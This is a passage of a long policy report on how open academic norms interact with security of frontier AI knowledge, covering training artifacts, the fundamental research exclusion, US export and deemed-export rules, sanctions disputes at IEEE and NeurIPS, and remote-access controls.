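# Open academic research norms and the security of frontier AI knowledge

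## What frontier AI knowledge consists of and why research is open

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, but the underlying science came from universities and company laboratories in many countries, which published most of it. US law has long protected that practice through the fundamental research exclusion, which keeps the results of research intended for publication outside export controls. Governments now regard frontier AI as strategically sensitive because a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Officials, universities and companies therefore have to decide which parts of AI knowledge should stay open. Most of the rules and the disputes over them are American.

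### How a frontier model comes about

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets those numbers, and anyone with the file of final weights can run the model and alter it. The leading companies disclose little about how they train their models. Stanford University (2025) found in its index of AI developers' transparency that the whole industry was opaque about training data and compute. An open project is therefore a better source of information about how models are trained.

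One of the most fully documented is *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. It covers six models, the largest with a nominal 375 billion parameters. That model is somewhat behind the frontier. It came first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks against four open-weight models of the same period (models whose weights anyone may download), but it is weaker on expert-level science. It is also smaller than some rivals. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). As far as outsiders can tell, the stages of the work are probably much the same everywhere.

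The first stage, pre-training, gives the model most of its knowledge and uses most of the computing power. The K2 Team trained the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, repeatedly adjusting its weights to improve its prediction of the next token. Mid-training continued this process on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text and increased the amount of text the model can process at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000.

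Post-training then improved particular skills. The team trained five separate versions of the model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when unsure. Each version acted in a simulated environment, a checking program scored the outcome, and training reinforced the behavior that succeeded. The team merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes, and finished with a round of training on worked demonstrations. They ran tests throughout and used the results to help choose the data.

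### What the work leaves behind

This process produces some of the same outputs as any computational science: a paper describing the methods and results, the code that ran the experiments, and the data. In AI, it also produces the model's weights and the training recipe, which is the full set of choices developers make in training a model (data, architecture, settings, order of steps). A recipe combines many algorithmic insights. The RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems.

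Evaluations consist of tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, the software that runs those tests, and the resulting scores. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with serious harm. For example, ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can build working attacks that exploit recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on this benchmark. The last kind of frontier AI knowledge is tacit knowledge, the skill that researchers have but have not written down.

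The release that accompanies *K2-Horizon* makes it possible to put sizes and holders to each of these.

| Artifact | Size in K2-Horizon | Who holds it | How someone copies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | One report of more than 130 pages | Anyone, free online | Download |
| Weights | 758 GB for the largest model; 380 saved versions across all six | The university, its cloud storage at Amazon, the hosting site Hugging Face, anyone who has downloaded them | File copy |
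| Training data | 21.6 TB for pre-training | The university, Hugging Face, anyone who has downloaded them | File copy; released code can regenerate the data for later stages |
| Code | 17 repositories | The university, the code-hosting site GitHub, anyone who has downloaded it | File copy |
| Training recipe | A few pages of tables, plus logs of 58 training runs | Readers of the report, code and logs | Reading; using it takes a computing cluster |
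| Evaluations | Test software, tasks and scores | Readers of the report, users of the code | File copy |
| Tacit knowledge | No measurable size | The engineers | Conversation, teaching, hiring |

The weights are small for what they contain. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model fits on an ordinary external drive and can be transferred in under two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The pre-training data would take two days over the same connection.

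Recipes are far smaller, and a single insight may fit in a sentence. For example, the K2 Team had to choose how many tokens its largest model should process between weight updates, and began with a target of 67 million. It then trained small models at three sizes, using the scaled-down equivalent of that target and about half of it, with nine learning rates for each combination, for a total of 54 runs. The smaller setting cut the final training error by 2.7% to 5.1%. On text held back from training, the gain was at most 1.1%, and at one of the three sizes the smaller setting did slightly worse. The team halved the target anyway. This result took a computing cluster and some judgement to find, but it can be shared in one line of a table or, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say of some insights, in a brief conversation.

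Tacit knowledge is easiest to see when something breaks. Late in the first phase of pre-training, the largest model's measured prediction error jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from its last saved version, but the error jumped again at nearly the same step in five of the six attempts that got that far. Going back 3,500 steps got the run past that point. About a thousand steps later, the run hit more trouble and restarted over forty times from one saved version before another, deeper rollback fixed the problem. The team had deliberately written no automatic rule for such cases, so an engineer looks at the repeated failures and decides how far to go back. Anyone can now read about the episode, but engineers learn to judge how far to go back by running such training, and the team loses that judgment when they leave.

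Engineers who change employers take what they remember with them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from the firm Zeki Data on the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind over twelve months: 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. *Safeguarding Academia*, from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, lists practical knowledge and technical expertise among the targets of foreign intelligence services, along with unpublished results and passwords.

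A developer can release one artifact and withhold another. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3's weights online, while *K2-Horizon* and the Swiss project *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also open the training data and code so that others can retrace the work. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) comes with public recipes and test results for 48 runs of one model type but not the weights, so anyone who wants those models has to train them again. *Puro-2B* (2026) points out that a fully reproducible training process may still cost more than a small research group can pay.

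### Why science publishes

Publication lets outsiders catch errors, and how well they can do so depends on what researchers share. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) cites an earlier attempt to reproduce AI papers that succeeded for 6 of the 7 papers that shared both code and data (86%) and 5 of the 15 that shared only data (33%). With samples this small, the gap is suggestive at best. The paper also cites a larger effort in which one researcher rewrote the algorithms of 255 papers from scratch and reproduced 63.4% of the papers. This suggests that withholding the code gives limited protection to a technique described in a published paper.

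When an AI developer publishes nothing, outsiders have to take its word for what it claims. The Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis was an early critic of the lack of published studies behind Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company. He and his colleagues examined all 317 AI start-ups that had reached a valuation above $1 billion by 2025. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint, according to a *Science* article reproduced in Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*. The count excludes blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce results and release code, so it understates how much the companies disclose.

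Scientists also publish for credit. Priority generally goes to whoever publishes first, and appointment committees and grant panels look at publication lists. Companies that wanted to hire academics had to accommodate this. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that they offered recruits the right to keep publishing as well as higher pay. Zeki Data's researchers suspect that tighter publication rules have since made DeepMind less attractive to academics. Current and former staff who spoke to Nolan mostly gave other reasons for the departures, including money, morale and stock in rival companies, so the effect of the rules is hard to isolate.

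Open research also lets developers build on other people's results. The K2 Team, at a laboratory in Abu Dhabi, based its first guess at a batch size, the 67 million tokens above, on the published figure for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Three of its smaller models copy their basic dimensions from Qwen3, another Chinese family, and all six use the transformer, the architecture that Google researchers described in 2017.

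Students learn to do research in a similar way, by rebuilding published work and then adding to it, and their own papers help them get their next position. Some of this work is possible on a modest budget. A self-described poor lab trained the model in *Puro-2B* on consumer graphics hardware for less than $5,090. A student whose results must stay secret has little to show an employer, and fellow students cannot learn from the work.

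### Why AI research was unusually open

Until about 2020, AI research was open even by academic standards. Researchers posted preprints, which are papers made public before peer review, and increasingly published their code with them. Coakley and colleagues used language models to assess 56,800 papers from five leading conferences and found that the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The rise began before conferences introduced checklists asking for code and data, which suggests that sharing was more a habit of the field than a response to rules. Sharing was also easy because an AI experiment is mostly software, which costs almost nothing to copy.

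Companies also published their research openly. Eastwood, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, says academia and industry shared the field fairly evenly until the early 2000s, after which industry pulled ahead in computing power and data. The academics whom companies hired kept publishing, and universities built on their work. Companies had little to lose by publishing while few products depended on the results. The transformer paper later became the standard example of what a company can lose. Google patented parts of the technology, but the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla doubts, in the *Science* article, that anybody pays for it. A drug company can publish a discovery and still rely on its patent, but the developer of a training method would find that much harder.

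Semafor reported that after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, leading companies began asking staff to keep results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. According to Nolan, Google DeepMind later adopted stricter internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI.

The volume of open AI research is still growing, although the companies that train the most capable models now say less about how they do it. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) counts 33,061 AI preprints for 2024, more than twice the number for 2022. Of the 2024 preprints, 15,027 had only academic authors and 1,902 had only industry authors. Most of the others were collaborations or lacked usable affiliation data.

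### Four ways to close research off

Four kinds of restriction can keep AI knowledge from circulating.

- Export control requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technical information go abroad or, in some cases, reach a foreign person at home.
- Funding conditions tie a grant to the researcher's conduct, such as disclosing foreign support or staying out of certain foreign talent programmes.
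- Classification turns information into an official secret that only people with government clearance may see.
- Company secrecy keeps knowledge inside a firm through contracts, access controls and trade-secret law.

Company secrecy can extend beyond a firm's own staff. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish about their models (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

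The artifacts differ too much for any one restriction to suit them all. A licence requirement may stop a company from sending a 758 GB file abroad, but it is poorly suited to controlling what a researcher says over lunch. A secrecy agreement binds the employee who signed it, but not a stranger who has already downloaded the weights. Every restriction also makes it harder for other people to check the work or learn from it. The policy question is which restriction, if any, suits each artifact, and what would be lost by imposing it.

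## The fundamental research exclusion

The fundamental research exclusion grew out of a Cold War argument over whether the Soviet Union was getting American military technology from American universities. The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academies study of the question, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel published its findings as *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), which became known as the Corson report.

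The panel concluded that a substantial amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, much of it useful to the military, but that very little had come through universities or open publication. It worried more about the tacit knowledge that visitors gain from a long stay on a research project.

### The Corson criteria

The panel recommended leaving all university research, basic or applied, free of restrictions unless it involved a technology that met every one of four criteria:

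- The technology is developing rapidly and takes little time to get from basic science to application.
- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civil and military uses and involves techniques of process or production.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source of information about it, or any other friendly nations that could supply it guard it equally well.

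The clause about production techniques broadens the military criterion, since a civil technology can meet it without being tied to a particular weapon. The panel was thinking of work on large-scale integrated circuits, where university research led directly to manufacturing methods. A training recipe is probably the closest equivalent in AI. The criterion about other sources concerns whether a restriction could work, because stopping American researchers from publishing achieves little if a laboratory abroad publishes the same result.

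For technologies that met all four criteria, the panel advised the government to consider classification where government-supported research would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. For the remaining "gray area", it proposed written agreements with two possible terms. The government could bar nationals of designated countries from working directly on a project, though not from the campus or its classes. It could also ask to see certain manuscripts when researchers sent them to a publisher, and would then have 60 days to request changes but could not require them.

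The panel did not want the government to use export controls for gray areas in the university research it funded. The National Academies also called for drastic cuts to the list of militarily critical technologies, which was then about 700 pages long. Part of the list was classified, so researchers could not always find out whether it covered their work.

The panel's finding about universities reflected a strong consensus rather than a count of leaks. The finding also concerned an adversary that the panel doubted could put American science to direct military use in the near term. China has a large AI industry and can use a published training method much sooner, so the criteria apply to AI better than the finding does.

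### The 1985 directive

National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the Reagan administration's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), turned part of this advice into policy for federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. The directive defines fundamental research as scientific and engineering work, whether basic or applied, whose results researchers normally publish and circulate widely among their colleagues. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons.

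Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, agencies must use classification. An agency has to decide whether to classify research before awarding a grant and review its grants periodically afterwards. This excludes Corson's gray area, because an agency can only classify the work or leave it unrestricted.

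NSDD-189 bars agencies from restricting the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called that phrase a loophole. A memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive stressed that agencies kept any power Congress had expressly given them over unclassified information, and it did not urge caution in using that power. The export control acts are statutes of this kind, so NSDD-189 alone would not stop the government from requiring an export licence for an unclassified result.

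*Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes NSDD-189 as still current but under pressure, partly from security measures for fundamental research that the Pentagon announced early in 2026. The directive is also a presidential instruction to the executive branch, so a later president can withdraw it without Congress. In everyday work, researchers rely more on the export regulations.

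### How the export rule works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person (broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee) counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, even if it happens within the United States. A university with foreign doctoral students therefore has to know which of its knowledge the EAR cover.

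Two sections of the EAR exclude research from the regulations. Section 734.7, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Published* (2024), covers information that is already public or on its way to publication. Unclassified technology or software counts as published once anyone can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website. Authors may also send unpublished manuscripts, datasets or algorithms to co-authors, journal editors and reviewers, researchers doing fundamental research, and the organisers of open conferences, provided they intend the material to become public if the journal or conference accepts it.

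Publishing an item does not always remove it from control under the EAR. BIS still controls some published encryption software and certain published computer files for making firearms. It could presumably write a similar exception for other kinds of files.

Section 734.8 covers technology and software that arise during, or result from, fundamental research and that researchers have not yet published. A university can apply it by asking four questions.

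1. Is it technology or software? Technology here means, roughly, the information needed to develop, produce or use something. A physical object does not qualify, so a laboratory may need a licence to send a prototype chip abroad even when it can freely share the paper about the chip.
2. Did it arise during, or result from, research in science, engineering or mathematics of a kind that researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly?
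3. Do the researchers intend to publish it? Under the rule they have that intention only to the extent that they are free to publish without restriction.
4. Have the researchers accepted a restriction for proprietary or national security reasons?

If the answers are yes, yes, yes and no, the EAR do not apply to the result, and the researchers can discuss it with a colleague of any nationality. If any answer differs, the EAR apply to the result, provided it is the sort of thing they cover, but they do not always require a licence. Mayer Brown explain that this depends on the technology, the recipient's nationality and institution, and what the recipient will do with it.

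Most of the difficulty comes from the terms of grants and contracts. BIS treats the common ones as follows.

| Term of the grant or contract | Do the results stay outside the EAR? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A review to protect patent rights | Yes | That is its only purpose, and it delays the paper only temporarily |
| A sponsor's check for its own proprietary information | Yes | The check covers only information the sponsor supplied |
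| A federal agency's review of its own scientists' work | Yes | The agency has an appropriate system for such reviews |
| Government review that the researchers volunteer for | Yes | They release the work in line with the review and any controls that follow from it |
| A general reminder that export laws apply, or that the government may classify | Yes | None; BIS does not count this as a specific security control |
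| A government bar on non-US citizens joining the project | Sometimes | The university obeys the bar and remains free to publish |
| A sponsor's right to forbid publication | No | The results qualify once the restriction ends |

When the US government funds research and bars foreign staff from it, the results still qualify for the exclusion if the university complies and can publish freely. If the university lets a barred person join, it breaks the terms of the grant and loses the exclusion. BIS made no such allowance for bars imposed by private sponsors. Its definition covers only research for which the researchers "have not accepted restrictions", and it does not limit those restrictions to ones on publishing. A cautious university would therefore assume that a company's bar on foreign staff ends the exclusion.

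The exclusion covers the results of research but not its inputs. If a company gives a laboratory software that is subject to the EAR, the software remains subject to the EAR even if the laboratory publishes everything it learns. However, if the company intends to publish material such as a draft or an algorithm, it can share that material with researchers doing fundamental research, and section 734.7 treats the material as already published.

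### One study under three contracts

Suppose a university wants to measure how batch size affects pre-training, as the K2 Team did. An American company lends it unpublished training code that the company intends to keep secret. The code remains subject to the EAR throughout the project. Before a foreign student opens it, the university has to check how the EAR classify the code and whether the student's nationality means a licence is required. Much ordinary commercial software needs no licence for most countries, but the university cannot assume this is true of the code it borrowed.

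In the first version of the contract, the university may publish all its results, and the company has 30 days to check that the manuscript does not reveal its code. BIS allows this kind of review, so the measurements and conclusions fall outside the EAR from the start. The company can ask the authors to remove a passage that reproduces its code, but not a finding that would help its competitors, because the review would then have a second purpose. The researchers' modified version of the program still contains the company's code, so they cannot release it. Other laboratories can read the result but would have to write their own program to check it.

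The second contract permits publication "with the company's written consent". The results lose the exclusion even if the company has never refused consent, because the researchers are not free to publish. A single line in a table of batch sizes may be subject to the EAR, and explaining it to a foreign student may be a deemed export. If the company later consents without conditions, the results regain the exclusion.

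A third contract lets the university publish everything but allows only US citizens and permanent residents to work on the project. The company may only want to protect its code, but it has asked the researchers to accept a restriction on the research itself. Restricting access to the code alone would be safer. A foreign student could then help design the experiment and analyse the measurements while colleagues ran the program.

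### Company laboratories

Section 734.8 does not require that the research take place at a university or receive government funding. A company laboratory that intends to publish a study of training methods gets the same exclusion as a university department. Once the company decides to keep the results proprietary, they become subject to the EAR if they otherwise fall within the regulations' scope.

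Many results at a frontier AI company fall between these two cases, such as those in the papers that Google DeepMind embargoes for six months. BIS permits delays to protect patents and checks on a sponsor's information, but its list does not include an employer's embargo for competitive reasons. On a plain reading of the rule, the findings are subject to the EAR until the embargo ends. It is less clear how the rule applies to a paper that is only waiting for a manager to read it.

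The Corson panel considered how much an adversary would gain from a technology and who else had it, but neither factor matters under section 734.8. A training recipe that would save a Chinese competitor a year of work qualifies if its developers intend to publish it. Trade secrets do not qualify, even trivial ones. This makes the rule much easier to apply, because a university knows what its contracts permit but can only guess what a foreign military needs.

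It also means that company secrecy and export control reinforce each other. When the leading AI companies began to publish less after 2022, the EAR could cover more of their knowledge, even though the regulations had not changed. A company can reverse this for its own unclassified recipe by posting it online for anyone to read.

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons and related technical data, are stricter for companies. The ITAR's provision for fundamental research covers only accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States. A company's findings can still enter the public domain in other ways, such as through journals and libraries, but an intention to publish does not exempt them from control before then. Government-funded university research loses the ITAR provision if specific controls on access and dissemination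 apply to its results, but it can keep the EAR exclusion by complying with those controls. Most research on general-purpose models falls under the EAR, but a project to adapt a model for guiding missiles could come under the ITAR.

### Peer review with sanctioned institutions

Peer review is a hard case because reviewers read a paper before the public can. On 16 May 2019, BIS added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List, which names organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with items subject to the EAR. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association in New York that publishes many of the main computing journals, had to decide whether Huawei's engineers could keep reviewing papers.

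IEEE (2019) at first restricted peer review by employees of listed companies. Its guidance of 22 May let them submit papers and attend open conferences, but they could not see or review other authors' manuscripts until IEEE had accepted them, when a review could no longer affect the decision. Moura (2019) explained in *A message from the IEEE President* that IEEE had acted quickly to protect its volunteers from legal penalties and had asked the government for clarification. The South China Morning Post (2019) reported a strong backlash from Chinese scientists. On 2 June, IEEE let employees of listed companies act as editors and reviewers again.

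The legal basis was the provision on manuscripts in section 734.7. It explicitly mentions foreign journal reviewers and the organisers of open conferences, but not conference reviewers. In its published answers to members' questions, IEEE interpreted the exemption as covering both journal and conference reviewers. That matters in AI, where researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Employees of listed companies still could not take part in closed technical discussions, because participants do not intend to publish what they hear.

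A reviewer from a listed company gets an early look at a method and sometimes at the code. This advantage is often small, because many AI researchers post a preprint at about the time they submit. A journal that bars such reviewers loses their expertise and some of their colleagues' goodwill.

A similar dispute broke out in 2026 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but it involved financial sanctions, which the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers, rather than export controls. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the conference's handbook of 23 March ruled out "services", including peer review and publication, for people representing sanctioned institutions. OFAC can prohibit dealings with a sanctioned party even if no controlled technology changes hands, so a conference cannot rely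 on the EAR's exclusion for published information. IEEE had warned in 2019 that its guidance might not apply to a company that was also under OFAC sanctions.

The handbook linked to a Treasury search tool that covers many more organisations than NeurIPS had to exclude. Readers thought the ban covered Huawei and leading Chinese universities. The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, stopped funding travel to the conference. It also stopped counting NeurIPS papers as qualifying work in its funding programmes, as Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reports. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reports that two other Chinese associations urged their members not to submit papers.

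The organisers apologised on 27 March. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. The corrected policy applied only to OFAC's list of Specially Designated Nationals, the people and organisations under its most severe sanctions. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) found that the backlash was still spreading through Chinese universities in April.

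OFAC had backed down on a similar point in 2004, when it reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). The reversal allowed IEEE's journals to continue reviewing and copy-editing work from Iran and Cuba. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should at least disclose whether it had asked OFAC to exempt any sanctioned institutions. A later version of the NeurIPS handbook reduces the section on institutional eligibility to one line referring readers to State Department guidelines.

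## The deemed-export rule

When a result falls outside the fundamental research exclusion, the EAR apply to sharing it within the laboratory as well as to sending it abroad. Before sharing it with a foreign colleague, a researcher must establish what kind of information it is, whether the colleague would actually receive it, and which country the rules assign the colleague to. Most AI know-how needs no licence because it is not on the government's list of controlled items.

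### Release, person and country

The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, which is the compiled form of a program that a computer can run and a person cannot easily read. A foreign engineer may therefore use a compiled program even when a colleague would need a licence to show her how it works.

Under section 734.15 of the EAR, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items* explains that a foreign scientist does not receive technology merely by entering a high-containment laboratory or handling a controlled pathogen. By the same reasoning, a foreign visitor can walk through a data centre full of listed AI chips without a release,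 but an engineer who draws the circuits of one of those chips on a whiteboard for the visitor has released technology. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it added that a release happens when someone opens a file, not when they are merely able to open it.

The EAR treat a release to a foreign national as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. U.S. permanent residents are exempt, but people on student or work visas are not, so the rule covers most foreign doctoral students and many foreign employees of AI companies.

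The arms regulations, the ITAR, count every citizenship a person holds or has ever held, as well as any permanent residence. An engineer who left China, became a Canadian citizen and now works in Boston on a visa counts as Canadian under the EAR, but under the ITAR, showing her technical data about a weapon is an export to both Canada and China. The State Department's policy is to refuse licences for China.

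### What counts as technology

The Commerce Control List sets out the goods, software and technology that need a licence for at least some destinations. Many chips fall under entry 3A001, and entry 3E001 covers the technology for developing or producing them. Anything that the EAR cover but the list does not mention falls into a catch-all class called EAR99, and exporters seldom need a licence for it.

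A typical technology entry depends on a listed item. Information falls under the entry only if it is "required" for the development, production or use of that item, and the EAR define each of these words:

- Development means every stage before serial production, from design research to testing prototypes.
- Production means every stage of making the item, including assembly and quality assurance.
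- Use means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Information has to cover all six to count.
- Required information is only the part "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance that puts the item on the list.

In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general proposed that any one of the six activities should count as "use". Universities objected that foreign students would then need licences to operate ordinary laboratory equipment, and BIS kept the existing definition in 2006.

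That decision still matters for AI. A training recipe describes how to run thousands of chips for weeks, but not how to design or manufacture them. The chips may well be on the list, but the recipe is not "required" for their listed performance, which they can reach regardless of what program they run. To control the recipe as technology, BIS would have to list the recipe itself or the model it produces.

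The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried listing models once, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which created entry 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The government never enforced the framework, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed the entry, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

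Some AI work is on the control list. A company that designs its own AI chips holds listed chip technology, and software that gives a military-grade radar or sonar its controlled performance may be listed too. The government can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of who will receive it or how they will use it. It relied partly on such a power in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models.

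### The licence decision

An employer that needs a licence applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) with a letter of explanation and the employee's résumé. According to the licensing guidelines in BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, the letter describes the technology, the form in which the employee will receive it, the place of work and the steps the employer will take to prevent unauthorised access. The résumé gives the employee's place of birth, other citizenships, education, jobs since graduation and military service, and the applicant must explain any gaps. On the application form, applicants usually value the transfer at a nominal $1 per person.

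Under its stated policy, BIS approves an application if its licensing policy allows the same technology to go to the employee's home country, there is no unacceptable risk of diversion to unauthorised uses or users, and the employer accepts the terms of the licence. If BIS would refuse to send the technology to that country, the employee's qualifications cannot change the outcome.

The standard terms limit a licence to two years and to the minimum technology the employee needs for the job. The employee certifies in writing that he or she will not pass the technology on without whatever authorisation the EAR require. For chip designers, the standard terms in the guidelines also cap access at the 65-nanometre generation of chips, which dates the terms to the 2000s, and bar access to "neutral network technology", presumably a misprint for "neural network technology".

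The EAR give the reviewing agencies 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, not counting time BIS spends waiting for more information from the applicant. For a student who has joined a one-year project, 90 days is about a quarter of the project.

### Three colleagues and three files

Suppose an American company in California designs chips and trains AI models. Three of its engineers want to look at the same files. One is a Brazilian citizen with US permanent residence, one is a Canadian citizen on a work visa, and one is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. None of them has any other citizenship or permanent residence.

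They start with the unpublished design of an analog-to-digital converter, a chip that turns radio or sensor signals into numbers. The converter is fast enough to fall under entry 3A001, so its design is technology under 3E001. The permanent resident can open the file because the deemed-export rule does not apply to her. The Canadian is a foreign person but can open it without a licence, because the control on this technology requires one for every country except Canada. The Chinese engineer needs a licence, and he may not get one that covers this file, because BIS's standard terms for chip designers exclude design technology for some categories of fast converter.

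The engineers then turn to the design of a stack of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips and is one of the components the United States most wants to keep from China. In December 2024 BIS introduced a licence requirement for sending this technology to China, but it does not apply to deemed exports (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). The Chinese engineer can therefore study the design in California, although the company would need a licence to email it to Shanghai.

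The training code is subject to the EAR because it is source code that the company has not published and does not intend to publish. It has no entry on the Commerce Control List, however, so it is classified as EAR99.

| Engineer | Listed converter design | High-bandwidth memory design | Unpublished training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| US permanent resident | No licence | No licence | No licence |
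| Canadian on a work visa | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Licence | No licence in the United States | No licence |

The answers could change with the facts. If the Chinese engineer were on secondment from a company on the Entity List, showing him the training code might well require a licence. The company may also keep the code from all three as a trade secret, regardless of their nationality.

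The exemption for high-bandwidth memory was deliberate, even though an engineer who understands the design can take much of that knowledge home. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* describes the same exemption in other controls on chipmaking equipment from that month. BIS probably judged that American chip companies would lose more from cutting off their own foreign engineers than China would gain from what those engineers know. If so, the same reasoning applies at least as strongly to AI companies.

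### Remote use of software

A person can use a program on someone else's server without ever receiving a copy of it. BIS addressed this in three advisory opinions, which are its replies to companies' questions about how the rules apply to them. In 2009 it told a provider of computing power over the internet that providing it was not in itself an export. In 2011 it said that a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licences for foreign staff who maintained servers holding customers' data. In 2014 it applied similar reasoning to software that customers run on the provider's servers without downloading it.

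Industry has relied on these opinions ever since, and they were still on BIS's website in mid-2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). They all treat remote access as not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. When a foreign engineer uses a chip-design program through a browser, the program is not exported. But if she opens a colleague's controlled design file in it, she receives technology, and the deemed-export rule applies just as it would if the design were on paper.

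The opinions also allow Chinese companies to rent AI chips that they cannot buy. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It estimates that this would increase China's access to advanced AI computing power by about 60%.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over such access. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an earlier version stalled in the Senate, and the revised bill faces resistance from industry groups and foreign governments. The House passed the revised bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate had still not passed it in mid-November, when Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect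 access to American AI* that senators were considering several other bills on chips and China.

The House and Senate texts of the U.S. *Remote Access Security Act* differ a good deal. The House version covers any foreign person's access over a network to any item subject to the EAR, if the Commerce Secretary determines that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The user does not have to be abroad. On a plain reading, BIS could require a licence for a Chinese doctoral student in Boston to query a model on a server in Virginia, even though the student never sees the code or the weights.

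The U.S. Senate's version of the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is much narrower. It covers only items on the Commerce Control List, only users connected to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and only the rental of basic computing infrastructure. IAPS considers this too narrow because a Chinese company could train its model on a managed platform instead. IAPS recommends adding such platforms but keeping the restriction to listed items. Because the list has no entry for models, even that broader version would not cover ordinary use of an AI model.

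BIS has meanwhile regulated rented computing power through its controls on chips. Its November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 750 H100s. A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving the chips also needs a licence. The rule relies on BIS's existing power over where chips go and how their owners use them, and it does not make a researcher's remote session an export.

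### Prosecutions and penalties

The best-known prosecution of an academic came under the arms regulations. John Reece Roth, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force project to steer drones with plasma actuators, which use electrically charged gas to alter the flow of air over a wing. The Air Force had hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small Knoxville company, which passed part of the work to Roth's laboratory. Roth gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to the project's technical data. In 2006 he also took project documents on a trip to China, after the university's export control officer had warned him that the regulations covered the work.

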